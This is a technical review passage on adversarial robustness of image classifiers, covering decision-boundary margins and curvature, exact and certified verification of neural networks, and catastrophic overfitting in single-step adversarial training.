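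In the example of the three squares that no straight line can avoid, the A points are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), the B point is at (2, 1), and the radius is 0.8. A horizontal boundary at height 0.4 has margins of 0.4 for the A points and 0.6 for the B point, all smaller than the radius. The worst perturbation moves each A point 0.4 past the boundary but the B point only 0.2 past it, so moving the boundary up lowers the average loss. At height 0.5, all three margins are 0.5, and the B point's margin has shrunk by 0.1. A boundary that can bend could give all three points larger margins, but a single gradient step may not bend it in the right place.

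A margin below the radius can also shrink without competition between images, because the update lowers the loss at the point PGD found rather than at the nearest boundary point, as in Ding and colleagues' analysis. Xu and colleagues' experiment does not separate this cause from competition.

The percentages come from one update of each network, so they do not show that the same images keep losing margin. A later batch may push the boundary back. In both networks, about 70% of the images with small margins gained margin.

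### Giving small margins priority

To reduce these losses, Xu and colleagues train on the margins themselves, a method they call Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART). It adds to the clean loss a cost for each correctly classified image:

$$h(R)=\begin{cases}\frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R}, & R<r_0\\[2pt] 0, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The total cost changes at a rate of minus the sum of e<sup>−αR</sup> dR/dt, taken only over images closer than r₀. The same loss of margin therefore raises the total cost more at an image whose margin is already small, which makes it harder for an update to lower the total cost while shrinking that image's margin.

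In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the exponential has little effect, because with α set to 3 and r₀ to 16/255, the weight falls only from 1 at a margin of zero to 0.83 at r₀. The benefit probably comes more from the cut-off and from computing the gradient at the nearest boundary point instead of the point with the highest loss.

Finding the closest point on the decision boundary exactly requires a separate linear approximation for every wrong class. Xu and colleagues avoid this by replacing the highest wrong logit with a smooth approximation that is never below it. The resulting "soft" boundary lies slightly closer to the image than the real one, so the soft margin is a lower bound on the true margin. The computation needed to find the soft margin does not grow with the number of classes.

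In the network trained only on clean images, DyART cut the share of images losing margin from 29.2% to 15.3% among those with margins below 4/255. Xu and colleagues also trained a wide residual network to the end with each method and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes AutoPGD and Square Attack. Robust accuracy was 54.7% with DyART and 53.2% with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, and 20.8% and 16.1% at 16/255. Clean accuracy was almost the same at 8/255. If conflicting movement were the main obstacle to robustness, nearly halving it should have helped more at 8/255, although the share in one update may differ from the share during a full run.

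### Curvature of the loss

In theory, adversarial training should also flatten the boundary, because its objective favours short boundaries through dense data. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, tested this by training clean-trained networks further on DeepFool examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Afterwards, the boundary was straighter and farther from the image in two-dimensional slices through the input space.

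Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss at 100 test images, using the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the 3,072 colour values. Each eigenvalue gives the curvature along one direction. The logits of a ReLU network are linear within small regions, so exact second derivatives would miss the bending between regions. To include it, they compared gradients a small but finite distance apart. The extra training sharply reduced the curvature.

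As a result, weak attacks do almost as well as strong ones after the extra training, because one long step ends near the maximum when the loss is nearly linear. At a radius of 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network had 38.0% accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

A short calculation shows how curvature can reduce the margin. Suppose the loss must rise by c to reach the boundary, its gradient has length g, and its curvature in the direction of the gradient is ν. A quadratic approximation reaches the boundary at the L2 distance r that solves gr + νr²/2 = c, which is

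$$r=\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right).$$

With g = c = 1, the distance is 1 without curvature, 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.33 at ν = 12. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that if ν is the largest curvature in any direction, this r is a lower bound on the distance in the quadratic approximation. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the most curved direction. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, so the bound was close to exact only for the robust network.

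To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it, they trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 36.3% accuracy, compared with 0.0% for clean training and 43.7% for adversarial training. For wide networks, the penalty gave 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%. (The figures for adversarial training match those that Mądry and colleagues published, so they probably come from somewhat different networks.) Reducing curvature therefore accounts for much of the gain from adversarial training, but not all of it. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cites such results as evidence that flatness is a general property of robust models and not just a side effect of adversarial training.

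Flatness of the loss is different from flatness of the boundary, because rescaling the logits changes the curvature of the loss without moving the boundary. The slices through input space are direct evidence about the boundary, but there are only a few of them.

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, ran DeepFool on larger photographs, using 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images with a clean-trained and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The reported L2 distance to the boundary was 0.209 for the clean-trained network and 3.618 for the adversarially trained one, about 17 times larger. Despite the greater distance, DeepFool needed a median of two steps on the adversarially trained network, compared with four on the clean-trained one. It would need one step on an exactly linear network, so the lower count suggests that the adversarially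 trained network is closer to linear along the path. This is weaker evidence than a direct measurement of the boundary's curvature.

### Distance and curvature of the boundary itself

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary in many directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. The networks they compared classified all of these images correctly. For each image they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, and so on up to 50 directions. Both the clean-trained and the adversarially trained network were ResNet-50s.

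Their accuracy figures imply the following counts of images for which the boundary point they found lay beyond a given L2 distance.

| L2 distance | Clean, nearest direction | Clean, tenth direction | Adversarial, nearest direction | Adversarial, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

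The boundary is close in many directions. In the clean-trained network, 89 of the 100 images have boundary points within 0.25 in each of the first ten perpendicular directions. Paiton and colleagues also sampled random directions between the perpendicular ones and found that the distance to the boundary usually varied smoothly. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large connected areas rather than isolated points or thin spikes.

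Adversarial training moves the boundary much farther from the images, but not always past the training radius. That radius was 0.5, presumably in L2 distance, since an L-infinity perturbation of that size could turn any image grey. The search found the boundary within 0.5 for 28 of the 100 images. The true number could be higher, because the search gives only upper bounds on distance. The images come from the test set, and the min-max objective covers only training images.

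The L2 distances also give only a loose range for the L-infinity margin. An image with an L2 margin of 1 has an L-infinity margin between 1/√3072, or about 4.6/255, and 1. An L2 margin guarantees an L-infinity margin of 8/255 only if it exceeds 1.74.

The best boundaries for the two distances can also be very different. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this for two classes that lie on concentric spheres. The boundary with the largest L2 margin is the sphere halfway between them. For L-infinity, they place a cube on top of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer one. The cube's centre is equally far from both classes in L-infinity distance, so the best L-infinity boundary passes through it. With radii of 1 and 2 in 3,072 dimensions, the centre is 0.03 from the inner sphere, while the best L2 boundary is 0.5 from it. A network trained against L-infinity attacks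 may therefore have small L2 margins even if its training succeeded.

For curvature, Paiton and colleagues used the shape operator, which describes how fast the perpendicular to a surface turns as one moves along the surface. Its eigenvalues are the surface's principal curvatures. On a sphere of radius r, for example, they all equal 1/r in size. Along a unit direction v in the boundary, the curvature has size

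$$\frac{|v^{\top}\,\nabla_x^2\varphi\;v|}{\|\nabla_x\varphi\|_2}.$$

Dividing by the gradient's length makes the result independent of the scale of the logits, as a property of the boundary should be. Paiton and colleagues point out that some earlier papers omitted this division or used the curvature of the loss instead.

They measured the boundary's curvature at points around 50 of the images, using networks with smooth activations so that second derivatives exist. The adversarially trained network had a flatter boundary, both near adversarial examples and on paths between two test images. The difference was larger in the directions where the boundary is closest than in random directions.

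The paper's printed formula for the second derivatives has an index error that makes the matrix of second derivatives asymmetric. Rotating the coordinates until one axis is perpendicular to the boundary makes the affected term vanish. The paper suggests a rotation for numerical reasons, so the error may not have affected the measurements. The slices and the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also support the general finding, although they concern other networks.

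### Which classes lie nearby

The 50 perpendicular directions around an image usually lead to several wrong classes. Paiton and colleagues measured this variety as entropy, which is zero when every direction leads to the same class and highest when all nine wrong classes are equally common. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten labels. It rose most for deer, from 1.41 to 1.98, and fell for birds and ships.

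This may be because training pushes back whichever class is closest, which makes the distances to the different classes more equal. Paiton and colleagues note that the classes near an image then correspond less to the classes it resembles. The pattern is weaker in a larger network, a WideResNet-70, where entropy rose for only six labels. For cats, entropy rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in the first network but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in the WideResNet-70. With ten images per label, some of these differences may be due to chance.

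### Flat near an image, complicated across the dataset

The finding that robust boundaries are flatter is compatible with the claim by Mądry and colleagues that they can be "significantly more complicated", because the two rest on different comparisons. In their drawing, Mądry and colleagues compare the simplest boundary that separates the points with the simplest one that also avoids the squares around them. The curvature measurements are of the boundaries that clean and adversarial training actually produce. Clean training need not produce the simplest accurate boundary and can leave many small bends close to the images.

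A boundary can also be flat near every image but complicated as a whole. For example, the U-shaped boundary around the middle square can consist of three straight pieces joined at two corners. It is flat except at the corners, but it is more complicated than the single line that cuts through the squares.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use two concentric circles to show how the boundary's complexity can grow with the radius ε. Suppose the circles have radii 1 and 3, and the boundary is a polygon between them that stays at least ε away from both in L2 distance. A polygon with n sides fits only if cos(π/n) is at least (1 + ε)/(3 − ε). A triangle is enough for very small ε, but the polygon needs four sides at ε = 0.5, eight at 0.9 and 23 at 0.99. As ε approaches 1, the number of sides grows without limit, the corners flatten, and the polygon approaches a circle of radius 2, whose curvature is only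 1/2 everywhere.

*Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, 2022) looks for added complexity in real data, and also defines complexity as the number of linear pieces. For each training image, the method takes as many nearest neighbours from another class as there are input dimensions, and finds the weighted average of those neighbours that lies closest to the image. If this average is near enough, a robust classifier may have to give it the image's label. A flat boundary cannot do that and also classify all the neighbours correctly, because any weighted average of points on one side of a flat boundary lies on that side too.

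In the example with three squares, the closest average of the two A points to the B point is (2, 0), at a distance of 1. This is less than 1.12, which is half the distance from the B point to either A point. In CIFAR-10, Kienitz and colleagues found 132 averages that were each closer to its image than half the smallest distance between any two training images of different classes. The closest was at an L2 distance of 0.58.

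Kienitz and colleagues then checked how 13 published robust networks labelled the 132 averages, and compared them with the same architectures retrained on clean images. In the four pairs they report in full, the robust networks gave the average the label of its image in 79% to 94% of cases, and the clean-trained networks did so in 50% to 62%. They conclude that robust networks learn more complex boundaries.

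The result is good evidence that robust boundaries bend around these particular points more often. Part of it follows from larger margins, since a network whose margin exceeds the distance from the image to the average must give both the same label. The result does not establish that the whole boundary has more pieces, because the 132 averages come from 450,000 combinations of an image and another class, and clean-trained boundaries may have more bends elsewhere. Kienitz and colleagues assume that extra complexity near a point adds to the complexity of the whole boundary. Many of the averages are also blurred pictures without a recognisable object, so their correct label is unclear.

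The failure of small networks is only weak evidence that robust boundaries are more complicated, because Liu and colleagues found that training these networks can get stuck. The evidence for local flatness is stronger, at least for networks trained with a thorough search, since single-step training can leave the boundary distorted inside the ball. Whether robust boundaries are more complicated across a whole image dataset remains open. Settling this would require counting the bends along many paths between distant images, in clean-trained and robust networks with the same architecture.

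## Exact verification: points inside the ball that PGD misses

PGD can fail to find a misclassified input in an epsilon-ball even when one exists, so only a proof covering the whole ball can establish that the decision boundary lies outside it. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs. On small networks, they can determine for nearly every image whether the ball contains an adversarial example, which shows how often PGD misses one.

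### Bounds from below and from above

PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but proving robustness requires an upper bound, such as one below ln 2 for cross-entropy. Most verifiers instead compute a lower bound on the logit margin over the ball. If that bound is positive, the model is robust at the point.

Of such methods, interval arithmetic takes the least computation. It goes through the network layer by layer, computing lower and upper bounds on each unit's value over the ball. Suppose an input x ranges from −1 to 1 and the logit margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which doesn't show that the margin stays positive. The true minimum is 0.5, since the two units are never on together. Splitting the range at zero gives this exact value, because the second unit is off for x ≥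 0 and the first is off for x ≤ 0, so the bound on each half is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

An incomplete verifier stops at a loose bound, so it can prove some true statements but must leave others undecided. Given enough time, a complete verifier keeps splitting until it has either a proof or an adversarial example. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed exact L-infinity distances to chosen wrong classes for small digit classifiers without robust training. The best incomplete method they compared could guarantee less than half the true distance.

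### A network as a mixed-integer program

Tjeng and colleagues write the search for an adversarial example as a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The constraints that define the ball are already linear, since each pixel of the perturbed image must be within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. Convolutions and fully connected layers are linear equations. In a plain ReLU network, only the ReLU units and the final comparison of the logits still have to be put into this form.

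Let z be the input of a ReLU unit and y = max(z, 0) its output, and suppose z stays between l and u over the whole ball. If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off and y = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always on and y = z. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and the program gets a new variable a with these constraints:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

The constraints describe the ReLU exactly. When a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0.

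The last constraint requires some wrong class to have a higher logit than the true one. If the solver finds an image that satisfies all the constraints, that image is an adversarial example. If it shows that no such image exists, the network labels every point in the ball correctly (leaving aside exact ties).

The solver starts by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier but allows some impossible outputs. With l = −1 and u = 2, for instance, a unit with z = 0 may then output up to 2/3 instead of 0. If this relaxed problem has no solution, the proof is done. Otherwise, the solver sets one of the variables to 0 and then to 1, and treats the two cases separately. With k unstable units there can be 2<sup>k</sup> cases, so it helps to find tight values of l and u first and show that most units are stable. On one convolutional network, Tjeng and colleagues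 needed 3.5 seconds per image when they computed l and u for just the images in the ball, and 58 seconds when they computed them for all possible images.

### Two PGD-trained digit classifiers

Tjeng and colleagues applied the solver to two PGD-trained MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1. The adversarial error in the table is the share of the 10,000 test images whose ball contains a misclassified input, including images the network gets wrong without an attack.

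| Network | Clean error | Adversarial error found by PGD | Found by the solver | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two layers of 200 units | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% |
| Convolutional, 4,804 ReLU units | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% |

Exact verification shows that the fully connected network's decision boundary enters the balls around 572 correctly classified images. PGD missed 71 of these cases, about one in eight. Training the network at a radius of 0.15, somewhat larger than the radius verified, did not remove the misses.

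For the convolutional network, the solver reached its limit of 20 minutes per image on 300 images. PGD missed at least 11 of the 325 correctly classified images that the solver showed to be vulnerable. If all 300 undecided images were also vulnerable, PGD would have missed about half of the 625. I expect the true share to be much nearer the low end, though the evidence comes from a different network. Tjeng and colleagues set most of that network's small weights to zero, which made verification easier. The proved upper bound on the error fell from 30.8% to 18.3%, while the error found by the solver rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Most of the original gap between the two was apparently due to the solver's time limit.

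PGD-trained networks are harder to verify exactly than networks trained for verification. The PGD-trained convolutional network averaged 546 unstable units per image and took 136 seconds to verify, compared with 121 units and 3.5 seconds for the same architecture trained to minimise a provable bound.

All of these are test images, and Tjeng and colleagues did not report verification results for training images.

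### Misses near the edge of the ball

Tjeng and colleagues used exact margins to check which adversarial examples PGD misses. They ran PGD from a single random start on four convolutional networks, each trained on a provable bound at radii from 0.1 to 0.4. PGD nearly always succeeded when the margin was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the margin approached ε.

They attribute these misses to volume. A run of PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of some adversarial example. When the margin is just below ε, the boundary usually cuts off only a small piece of the ball, so the basins leading there are probably also small. If the boundary is flat, its normal has equal components, and the margin is 0.9ε, the corner it cuts off has 0.5% of the ball's area in two dimensions and about 3 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of its volume in ten.

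In this linear example, PGD still reaches the small corner from any starting point, because every gradient points to it. PGD can miss a small region only if the gradients from most of the ball also lead elsewhere, as they can in a deep network. Mądry and colleagues' 100,000 random starts could not rule this out.

PGD training may well leave such corners behind. Once the search stops finding misclassified inputs near an image, no update corrects the misclassified region that remains, which is likely to be at the edge of the ball. The boundary is then only slightly inside the ball, but the image still counts as non-robust at ε. Tjeng and colleagues point out that one could deliberately train a network to look robust by putting many margins just below ε.

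PGD missed a larger share of vulnerable images at larger radii. The published error rates for the four networks imply that it missed 11% of the correctly classified but vulnerable images at a radius of 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4.

The points PGD misses can reverse a comparison between networks. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) covers networks whose weights and activations take only two values, which makes exact verification faster. At the smallest test radius, training against larger perturbations raised the verified accuracy but lowered the accuracy under PGD, so anyone relying on PGD would have chosen the less robust network. The effect is probably weaker in ReLU networks, because binarised networks use step functions, which give PGD no useful gradient.

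### An "eight" that survives PGD

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe one case where PGD missed a misclassified input. They ran PGD on an "eight" from the MNIST test set, with a radius of 0.1, for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts. The network still classified the worst input PGD found as an "eight". An exact solver then found an input in the same ball that the network classified as a "two". The network had been trained on interval bounds, not on PGD examples, so this is a failure of the PGD attack rather than of PGD training.

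Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice through the original image, the input PGD found and the adversarial example the solver found. They give two reasons why PGD missed the adversarial example. First, the misclassified region occupies only a corner of the ball in this slice. PGD takes steps of a set size and projects back into the ball after each one, so unless the steps become small enough, it can bounce between the edges without landing in the corner. Second, over a large part of the slice, the gradient pushes the search towards the input PGD found, while the adversarial example lies in a different direction.

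The two causes probably work together, because the steps bounce only if the gradient's signs change along the way. If the signs stayed the same throughout the ball, signed steps with clipping would go straight to the correct corner, as they do for a linear classifier.

### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, reduces both problems by running four attacks and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of AutoPGD, which starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, so it can reach points that a fixed step would jump over. One version maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a loss that is built from differences between logits and doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The other two attacks are FAB and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so is unaffected by misleading ones.

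The combination matters because different attacks fail on different networks. Square Attack succeeded more often than PGD or AutoPGD on Liu and colleagues' small MNIST network, but less often than either on their CIFAR-10 network.

But AutoAttack still only tries inputs one at a time, several thousand for an image that survives. It therefore gives a better lower bound on the adversarial error than PGD, but no upper bound. An image that survives all four attacks may still have a misclassified point inside its ball, as was true of the "eight" after PGD.

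### Training on an upper bound

Certified training replaces the inner maximisation with a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss and minimises that. Gowal and colleagues use interval arithmetic. If the inputs to a linear layer lie in a box with centre μ and half-widths r, the outputs lie in a box with

$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where W is the layer's weight matrix, b its constants, and |W| the matrix of absolute values. A ReLU is applied to the two ends of each interval. At the output, the method takes the lowest possible logit for the true class and the highest possible logit for every other class. Cross-entropy on these pessimistic logits is at least as high as the true worst-case loss.

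If the bound on the loss falls below ln 2 at a training image, the decision boundary provably lies outside that image's ball, whereas a low loss in PGD training only suggests this. Computing the bound takes about two passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, one epoch of training with the bound took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for training with seven-step PGD.

The drawback is that training also penalises looseness in the bound. A network whose boundary lies outside every ball can still have a high loss if intervals cannot prove it, so training has to produce a network that intervals describe well. It did so on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where intervals alone proved robustness for 31.6% of test images by the end of training, and an exact solver raised that only to 32.0%. The radius has to increase gradually from zero during training. Without that schedule, Gowal and colleagues'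 networks reached at most 11.35% accuracy on MNIST, the same as labelling every digit a "one".

The table compares the two kinds of training on the same architecture. Accuracy under PGD is measured with 200 steps and 10 restarts, and the MNIST networks were trained at a radius of 0.4.

| Data and test radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
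| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.3% | 96.3% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Interval bounds | 98.3% | 93.9% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 84.5% | 58.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Interval bounds | 70.2% | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 79.7% | 24.1% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Interval bounds | 49.5% | 34.8% | 32.0% |

The dashes mark networks for which the solver could not prove anything useful in the time allowed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified training lowered clean accuracy by 30 percentage points. It appears to do better under attack there, but the PGD-trained network's 24.1% is a poor result for PGD training. Mądry and colleagues' much wider network reached 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

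Later methods combine attacks with bounds and lose less clean accuracy. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, train on attacks over enlarged balls and add an interval-based term that narrows the gap between the true problem and the verifier's approximation. In a 2026 benchmark, networks trained with a more recent method, MTL-IBP, have 83.5% clean and 66.0% verified accuracy at 2/255, and 57.2% and 35.5% at 8/255. Clean accuracy at the smaller radius is now close to what Gowal and colleagues got from PGD training, but the loss at 8/255 is still large.

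### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven entered in 2026. The verifier α,β-CROWN won in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

It avoids solving a linear program for every case. Instead it replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines above and below it and combines these into one linear function A·x′ + c that never exceeds the logit margin in the ball. The minimum of this function is

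$$A\cdot x + c - \epsilon\|A\|_1,$$

by the same calculation that gives a linear classifier its worst-case score. When the minimum is not positive, the verifier splits an unstable unit into its on and off cases and bounds both again, with many cases running in parallel on a graphics processor.

Recent additions to the verifier reduce the number of cases it must check. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, reuse finished proofs. If the verifier has ruled out an adversarial example with units 1 and 3 both off, it adds a constraint to every other case requiring at least one of them to be on. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, use linear constraints to remove parts of the ball that no longer need to be checked in a given case. This reduced the number of cases by up to 96%.

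Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent, solved 3,108. These totals include aircraft controllers, database components and other networks unrelated to image classification, and the proposers of several image benchmarks left out images that a simple method could verify, so the share of tasks solved is not a verified accuracy.

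The clearest examples of PGD-trained image classifiers among the tasks are two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, with about 70,000 parameters each. One was trained only on PGD examples at 2/255 and has 59.8% clean accuracy. Their tasks test robustness at only 1/255, on images for which 100-step PGD from 1,000 random starts found no adversarial example and a simple bound could not verify robustness. The competition also includes much larger networks, the largest with 138 million parameters, but some of that network's tasks allow changes to only one pixel.

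Even on networks built for verification, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, can leave some images undecided. Ladner and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP at 2/255. Verified accuracy is 66.0% for the standard network and 60.3% for the wider one, with 6.6% and 14.3% of images undecided after up to 1,000 seconds each. True robust accuracy is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so these results don't show which is more robust.

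Verifiers can also have bugs. SoundnessBench, one of the competition's benchmarks, contains adversarial examples planted where PGD has trouble finding them, to catch verifiers that wrongly certify robustness. In the main track, the organisers counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN. Very close to the boundary, rounding alone can change the label, so the same input may count as adversarial in one program and not in another.

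None of the 2026 benchmark descriptions includes a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255, the setting Mądry and colleagues used for their residual networks. The evidence about where such networks put the decision boundary still comes from attacks.

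## Single-step training: boundaries that bend inside the ball

PGD misses some of the adversarial examples that an exact verifier finds. FGSM training replaces PGD's repeated steps with a single step of length ε, and this weaker search can miss nearly all of those examples. The decision boundary can then run through the ball around almost every training image.

FGSM training is attractive because it is fast. Each attack step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so each training update takes two of these passes with FGSM and eight with seven-step PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM in 12 minutes. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes, over somewhat more epochs.

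### When one step is enough

One step finds the highest loss in the ball if the loss is linear there, or if each coordinate of its gradient keeps the same sign throughout.

A curved loss can break this condition. For example, take two classes, a radius of 8/255, and the line from an image to the FGSM corner. Let k be the fraction of the full step, so k = 0 is the image and k = 1 is the corner. Suppose the logit margin along the line is 2 − 3k. The margin at the corner is then −1, so the corner is misclassified, and training raises the margin there. The network could do this by making the slope shallower, which would push the boundary out past the corner. But it could also curve the margin, so that it becomes 2 − 12k + 12k².

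| Distance from the image | Logit margin | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.13 | right |
| 2/255 | −0.25 | 0.83 | wrong |
| 4/255 | −1 | 1.31 | wrong |
| 6/255 | −0.25 | 0.83 | wrong |
| 8/255 | 2 | 0.13 | right |

The boundary now crosses the line twice inside the ball, at about 1.7/255 and 6.3/255. The loss at the corner is as low as at the image, so FGSM training has almost nothing left to correct. The gradient at the image still points toward the corner and is four times as large as before, so the single step skips the misclassified inputs between the crossings every time. PGD with steps of 2/255 lands on a misclassified input at its first step and reaches the highest loss at its second.

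### The collapse during training

Real networks can go from the first situation to the second within one epoch. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked it in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). For about the first 22 epochs, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, and the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while test accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

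Wong and colleagues found that the collapse affects training images too. At essentially every training point, the network therefore lacks the robustness that the min-max objective is meant to produce, even though the training procedure computes a low loss.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every 25 batches and found that the drop in robust accuracy took about 75 batches. In a run with checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% between one checkpoint and the next, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the 200 to 300 batches before the drop, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32. Images with small logit margins tended to lose their robustness first, and a second, independently trained network lost robustness on the images in a similar order.

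### Boundary distortion

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, showed that the boundary bends in this way. They took images that the network classified correctly both without a perturbation and after the full FGSM step, and checked 100 points on the line between the two. They define distortion as the share of these images with a misclassified point on that line.

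In a 200-epoch run at 8/255 with single steps from random starts, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD collapsed. It disappeared around epoch 45, and the network became robust again. The distortion and the collapse in accuracy returned together after epoch 71 and lasted to the end of the run. During the second collapse, the squared length of the loss gradient at the images rose to about 35 times its earlier value, which is consistent with the steeper slope in the example.

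PGD also finds smaller perturbations, which is consistent with the model making errors in the interior of the ball. Wong and colleagues saw the changes to individual colour values move away from ±ε after a collapse. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the same shift for another multi-step attack.

A single hump along one line is too simple a picture of the loss surface. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, although ten-step PGD broke the network. Three such steps would easily find the error in the example above, so the real loss surface must cause short searches to fail in other ways.

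Training with other single-step attacks can fail without distorting the boundary. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, compared FGSM training with training on one step of DeepFool, which computes its own step length. After FGSM training collapsed, a new piece of boundary appeared along the attack direction. With DeepFool, no new piece appeared, and larger perturbations remained more effective than smaller ones. Instead, the attack's steps became too short to reach the boundary.

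### The radius and the random start

On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM training worked up to a radius of 6/255 without a random start and up to 9/255 with one. At 10/255, the network trained with a random start had 0% accuracy under PGD. These limits come from 30-epoch runs of one architecture, and longer training can lower them, as the collapse Kim and colleagues saw at 8/255 shows. On ImageNet at 6/255, by contrast, the network trained with a random start did worse, with 0.1% accuracy under PGD compared with 20.6% for the one trained without it, though each result comes from a single run.

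Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by producing varied perturbations, including some in the interior of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every perturbation found by ten-step PGD to a corner of the ball before training on it. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so interior perturbations are not necessary.

They argue that random starts help by making the perturbations shorter, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. For a start drawn evenly from the ball, followed by a step of length α and clipping, the mean squared change per coordinate is

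$$-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}.$$

The table applies this formula to Wong and colleagues' runs at a radius of 8/255. The third column gives the square root of the mean squared change.

| Start | Step | Typical change per colour value | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image itself | 8/255 | 8.0/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random | 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
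| Random | 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 8.0/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

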